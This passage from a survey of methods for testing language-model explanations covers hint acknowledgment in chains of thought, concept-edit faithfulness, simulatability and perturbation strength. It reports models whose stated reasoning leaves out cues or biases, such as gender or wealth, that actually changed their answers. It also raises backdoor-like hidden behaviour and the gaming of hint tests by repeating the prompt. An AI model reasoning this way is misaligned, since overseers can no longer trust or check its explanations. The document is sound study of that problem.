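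In a separate experiment, they applied the method to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases. The text's share of the attribution rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest. These cases had no planted shortcut, so the result shows that the method can run on such a model, but not that it can find the model's shortcuts.

### Whether planted shortcuts are too simple

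A planted token such as "#0" always determines the label and has no other meaning. A natural cue such as "not" predicts the label less reliably and often matters to the correct answer. An explainer that finds "#0" might therefore miss a model's excessive reliance on "not".

Bastings and colleagues reply that their two-token shortcuts resemble some natural ones. Earlier studies had found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". No single token in that phrase is enough to form the shortcut, and the order of the tokens matters, as in the planted pairs. They also argue that shortcuts based on particular words are the ones that word scores can be expected to reveal. They admit that other kinds of shortcut might give different results.

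The objection weakens the good results more than the bad ones. If integrated gradients with a zero baseline usually fail to rank "#0" first in a BERT model that depends on it completely, there is little reason to trust them to find a subtler cue. But the high precision of gradient length may not carry over to a word that affects the prediction only slightly.

Explanations are harder to check when the planted shortcuts are more natural. If testers used an ordinary word that agreed with the label only 80% of the time, the model could predict labels better by also using the rest of the text. The testers could then no longer be sure which words should come first in a given explanation. They would have to edit each text to find out, as Ye and colleagues did with models that had learned their shortcuts from ordinary training data.

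## Checking the explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its answer in words. Asked whether eagles can fly, it might answer "yes" and add "all birds can fly". An attribution would only give each word of the question a score. The written explanation is easier to test because it implies answers to other questions. A model that followed this rule would also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", so a tester can ask that question and check the answer.

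Written explanations also have a weaker connection to the model's behaviour than the scores that LIME and integrated gradients compute from its outputs or gradients. The model generates a written explanation like any other text, after training on explanations that people wrote. The explanation can sound sensible whether or not it describes how the model reached the answer.

A model writes a post-hoc explanation after its answer, whereas it writes a chain of thought first and then uses it as part of the input for generating the answer. The answer can therefore depend on the chain of thought, but it can also depend directly on the question. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, called reasoning traces, which they keep separate from their final reply.

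The tests in this section compare a model's written explanation with its behaviour under perturbation. Agreement between the two is called self-consistency, a name also used for an unrelated method of taking a majority vote over several answers.

### Adding a cue

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced one such test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added an irrelevant cue to the prompt that favours one answer, such as a suggestion from the user or a set of worked examples in which the answer is always (A). An explanation fails if the cue changes the answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention the cue.

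*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with the question of whether 3! is (A) 3 or (B) 6. Without a suggested answer, the model writes that 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 and picks (B). When the user suggests (A), it writes that 3! = 3 and picks (A). Someone who read only the second chain of thought would think the model can't compute factorials.

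Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and found that cues changed the answers without appearing in the explanations. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Five of the hints are sentences or tags in the prompt, and the sixth moves the wrong answer to position (A). Young's measure is

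acknowledgment rate = (cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint) / (cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one)

Across the five written hints, the rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

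These rates are much higher than the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 that Young cites from the 2025 study that introduced the six kinds of hint. Much of the difference probably comes from the method, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledgment, and the provider may also have updated the model. Another study that Young cites provides better evidence of a change since 2023. It found that three reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often than comparable models without reasoning training, although it used only one kind of hint.

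The rates also depend on the judging method. For the main results, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. Young's second method searched for phrases such as "professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining cases to three other language models.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
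|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. A chain of thought might contain the professor's opinion, a stated plan to check the answer independently, and then an argument for the professor's answer. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a reader could conclude that the professor's opinion didn't affect the answer.

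Some answers would have changed even without the hint, and in those cases leaving it out of the explanation is correct. The reordering hint, which adds no text, produced 186 changes to the target answer in almost 6,000 runs. If 186 of the 650 changes after the earlier-conversation hint were also accidental, and none of those chains of thought acknowledged the hint, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Asking each question twice without a hint would have given a better estimate of how many answers change by accident.

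Young also searched the reasoning traces and the final replies separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their replies. A simpler explanation is that replies to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the trace, whatever it contains. Either way, someone who sees only the replies will miss most of the hints. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a companion analysis apparently of the same runs, Young (2026) found that neither the trace nor the reply mentioned the hint in 11.8% of cases where a model followed it.

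Researchers disagree about whether an explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw the model towards option (C), and the model might then find an argument for (C) that determines its answer. The argument would be an accurate but incomplete explanation. The omission still matters to someone looking for spurious features, because the explanation doesn't show that the answer depends on the hint.

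### Editing the concepts in a question

Adding a cue to a question tests only whether the model relies on that cue. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead edit information already in the question. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited personal traits, skills and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

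Their method compares two quantities for each concept in a question, such as the applicants' ages or genders. The causal effect measures how far the model's answers move when the concept changes:

causal effect = average over edits of Σ P(y | edited question) log [P(y | edited question) / P(y | original question)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. The result is 0 if the edits never change the probabilities. For the gender swap, it is 0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The second quantity, the explanation-implied effect, is the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason, which is 0 for gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across the concepts in a question.

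GPT-4o identifies the concepts in each question, writes the edited questions and labels the concepts that each explanation cites. The tested model answers each question 50 times. Because a single question has few concepts, a statistical model pools information from all questions in a dataset. Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from each of two datasets, BBQ (a test for social bias) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The table shows average scores with 90% intervals.

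| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. The results for individual questions are more useful. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and one of them asks for help with the measurements. When asked who is incompetent, all three models nearly always answered that this can't be determined.

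| Concept | GPT-3.5, effect / cited | GPT-4o, effect / cited |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 100% | 0.03 / 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 2% | 0.03 / 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 2% | 0.64 / 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. GPT-4o scores −0.34 on this question, while GPT-3.5 scores 0.72, even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth either. A model can therefore score well despite the omission that a tester most needs to know about.

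When GPT-4o removed the information about wealth from the question, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. Their explanations had said they didn't choose because the question was ambiguous, but it was just as ambiguous without that information. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models decline when a question mentions social groups. This may be a sensible policy, but the explanations don't reveal it.

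In MedQA, a model's explanation can omit a legitimate influence on its answer. For one question about a patient who collapsed and refused treatment, removing her mental status on arrival changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than removing any other concept (an effect of 0.32), yet no explanation cited it. Every explanation cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Mental status is relevant in a psychiatric case, so the explanations are flawed, but the answers may still be sound.

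### Predicting other answers from the explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures the simulatability of written explanations, meaning how well a reader can use them to predict the model's answers to related questions. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked if it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, explaining that people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" again when asked if pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

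For each explanation, language models write related questions. People then infer the model's answers from its explanation, or mark a question as unpredictable. Over the predictable questions,

precision = (number of questions for which the prediction matches the model's answer) / (number of predictable questions)

Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of predictable questions. An explanation that covers only pork dishes has lower generality than one that covers all meat dishes. Generality was practically uncorrelated with precision.

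They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, and on SHP, where the model picks the better of two replies to a post. On SHP, GPT-4 made the predictions in place of people.

| Model and explanation | Precision, StrategyQA | Precision, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, post-hoc | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1% | 93.0% |
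| GPT-4, post-hoc | 83.9% | 91.5% |

A chain of thought was not a better guide than an explanation written after the answer. To check the method, Chen and colleagues made the models explain the answer they had rejected. Precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a very misleading explanation.

It is less clear that the ordinary explanations helped. The models answered about 76% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. If the new questions were about as difficult, a person who knew the right answers and ignored the explanations would have predicted about 76% of the models' answers, close to the average precision of 79.8%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) avoids this problem by having people and language models make predictions both before and after they see the explanation.

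Precision was also almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of how factual and logical an explanation was (r = 0.012). Noise may partly explain this, because each explanation's precision depends on only a few questions. But if the true correlation is close to zero, training models to write explanations that people like won't make the explanations better guides to the models' behaviour.

### Asking follow-up questions

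*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) derives new questions from a model's explanation, whereas *Are Red Roses Red?* used a program to derive them from the model's answer. The system first breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. It then looks for statements that connect one of the answer options with something in the explanation. A language model turns these statements into a yes/no question with an expected answer, which is the one the tested model should give if it agrees with its own explanation.

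In one example, a bisexual friend talks about nail polish and a gay friend talks about sports. The question is which friend is interested in more stereotypically feminine activities. The tested model picks the bisexual friend and gives the explanation that discussing nail polish is such an activity. The follow-up question is whether discussing nail polish trends implies an interest in stereotypically feminine activities. If the model answers "no", it contradicts its explanation, and something else may have determined its choice.

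Villa and colleagues evaluated the questions their system generated from 20 explanations by Flan-UL2, an older language model. They did not measure how often models contradict themselves. In the best version of their system, 18 of 40 attempts produced a question that could reveal a contradiction and had the right expected answer. Another 12 attempts produced no usable output. The best version that relied on a language model alone, without extracting statements, succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts. It failed outright less often, but more of its questions were useless. The difference in success rate (45% versus 38%) could be due to chance.

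The expected answers need checking because they can conflict. From one explanation, the system generated a question asking whether donating items implies giving items, with the expected answer "yes", and another asking "Is donating items giving?", with the expected answer "no". A model could hardly satisfy both. The explanation was confused, since it described a donor as giving but then named someone else as the person who was giving. A contradiction in the follow-up answers would then reveal little about how the model made its choice.

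### Measuring the strength of an edit

Another way to test a chain of thought is to insert a mistake into it and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not be using the chain of thought, or the mistake may be too trivial to matter. Suppose the question is what happens to bacon on a hot stove, and the inserted mistake calls bacon a vegetable. The argument about overcooking still works, so the answer should stay the same.

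Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, therefore rate each edit by its effect on the original reasoning:

| Strength | Effect of the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not interfere with the reasoning | One litre of feathers is compared with two litres of iron nails instead of one, and the feathers are still lighter |
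| 1 | May interfere slightly, but every option keeps its support | The last step names the same option letter with another option's text |
| 2 | Weakens or removes support for an option without clearly supporting another | Salt water now weighs 525 grams, which is not among the options |
| 3 | Clearly shifts support to another option | A red giant star has "gained" hydrogen and become hotter, instead of running out of hydrogen and cooling |

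One person rated 96 edited questions and 96 edited chains of thought. Le and colleagues compared these ratings with three automatic measures, excluding the 16 edits of each type that they used as examples. Ratings by Gemini 3 Flash, which had the rating guide and the original reasoning in its prompt, correlated with the human ratings at 0.885 for questions and 0.888 for chains of thought. The distance between numerical representations (embeddings) of the original and edited texts had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.10 and −0.06). A measure of how predictable the words are did little better (0.07 and −0.28). These two measures compare only the texts, and a large change in wording or meaning can leave the argument intact.

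The middle of the scale is less reliable than the ends. A second person rated 18 edits of each type. On chains of thought, the two raters agreed well for strengths 0 and 3 (κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly for strengths 1 and 2 (κ = 0.19).

Le and colleagues had Gemini rate the strength of the edited reasoning steps from *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025). In every dataset, more than half of the edits scored 0 or 1, and for most models fewer than 10% scored 3. Each edit also changes only one step. A test that requires every such edit to change the answer will understate how self-consistent models are.

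Le and colleagues then calculated a separate flip rate, FR(s), for each strength s. FR(3) measures responsiveness to strong edits and should be high, while FR(0) measures robustness to edits that don't matter and should be close to zero. They tested four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 230 questions from each of four datasets. In general, flip rates rose with strength and were higher for edits to the question than for edits to the reasoning. When Llama 3 8B answered science questions from ARC-Challenge, strong edits to the question changed 84% of its answers, and strong edits to the reasoning changed 29%. At strength 0, the rates were about 15% and 4%.

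The difference FR(3) − FR(0) combines the two measures. Each cell of this table gives two figures in percentage points, the first for edited reasoning and the second for edited questions.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 70.7 / 53.6 | 45.2 / 37.8 | 96.0 / 12.6 | 37.5 / 37.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 36.2 / 51.9 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 23.2 / 41.0 | 55.2 / 57.8 |
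| Phi-3-mini | 34.5 / 63.3 | 53.7 / 59.1 | 36.1 / 43.5 | 53.2 / 53.2 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 24.7 / 68.5 | 34.7 / 53.0 | 47.2 / 60.9 | 50.1 / 42.3 |

On ARC-Challenge, the smaller Llama model has the highest score for edited reasoning and the larger one has the lowest, but the larger one is best for edited questions. Le and colleagues conclude that models should be compared only under the same type of edit. The scores for edited reasoning are less certain because strong edits to the reasoning are rare.

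The clearest fault is over-sensitivity to the question. Edits of strength 0 often changed more than 20% of the answers. In the feathers and nails example, one model correctly answered that the feathers have less mass, then switched to "greater" after an edit added a second litre of nails, which made the correct answer even more obvious. Gemini may have underrated some of these edits, but its ratings are probably too accurate for that to explain most of the changes.

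The low flip rates for edited reasoning are harder to interpret. Tutek and colleagues used only questions that the models answered the same way with and without a chain of thought. The models therefore didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, which makes them less likely to change an answer when someone corrupts the reasoning. In the red giant example, the model kept its original, correct answer that the star burns at a cooler temperature. Ignoring a false statement is sensible, but it also suggests that the answer did not depend on that part of the explanation.

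### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, propose self-consistency checks as a way to measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank object that such checks cannot measure it. Their argument has four steps:

1. A faithful explanation accurately describes the process inside the model that produced the answer.
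2. The existing tests change the text and compare outputs, without examining that process.
3. The same outputs can come from different processes. A model may produce its answers and its explanations in separate ways that happen to agree, or its training may have taught it to hide a behaviour until some trigger appears.
4. Agreement between explanations and behaviour is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and the tests measure only the agreement.

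They support the argument by running the tests on the same 11 language models, from GPT-2 to Falcon-40B, with 100 examples per task. On an inference task, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters passed 65% of the time when one test inserted words into the input, but only 1% of the time when another added a biasing cue. GPT-2 passed the cue test on every example and failed on every example when a test cut its chain of thought short, because it hardly ever changes its answer. Keeping the answer counts as a success in the cue test and as a failure in the chain-of-thought test.

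Le and colleagues agree that a self-consistent model may still use a different process from the one it describes, and that only an analysis of its internals could show whether it does. They still value consistency tests because these help people understand a model's behaviour and don't depend on its design. Villa and colleagues add that users often have no access to a model's internals.

Another reply, to the second step, is that changing the input and observing the output is an experiment on the model's internal process, even if it doesn't reveal the details. Whether this is enough depends on the explanation. If GPT-3.5 explains its choice of nurse by skills and age, that explanation implies that gender made no difference, and swapping the genders tests this. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of the effects of such changes on a model's answers, though Parcalabescu and Frank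 still classify their method as a test of self-consistency. The objection is stronger for an explanation that describes intermediate steps, such as multiplying 2 by 3 before adding 1, because many calculations produce the same outputs.

The disagreement between the tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they check different claims. An explanation can omit a biasing cue and still correctly identify the words that mattered in the original question, in which case the tests should give different results.

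Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own measure, CC-SHAP, which doesn't require editing the question. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then scores the similarity of the two sets of contributions from −1 to 1. They regard similar contributions as another necessary condition for faithfulness but don't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness itself. Even the necessary condition is doubtful. For example, an explanation that the soup is good because the review calls it "not bad" has to mention the soup, so the word "soup" contributes to the explanation even if it had no effect on the answer.

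If the edit was sound and the answer didn't change by accident, a failed test shows that the explanation is wrong or incomplete for that input. The nursing applicants result is an example, because no explanation that leaves out gender can account for the reversed preference. Other failures can occur even when the explanation matches the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may explain that omnivores can use chopsticks but answer "no" for pigs because it hasn't learned that pigs are omnivores. A reader who knows that they are would then predict the wrong answer.

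Passing a consistency test shows only that the explanation agreed with the model's behaviour on the edits the tester tried. Parcalabescu and Frank compare testers to police officers who may have to question a suspect for hours before the suspect's story becomes inconsistent. A model could also pass a test of whether it mentions hints by repeating the whole prompt in its chain of thought, whether or not the hints affected its answer. To detect this, the tester can count how often the model also cites hints that left its answer unchanged.
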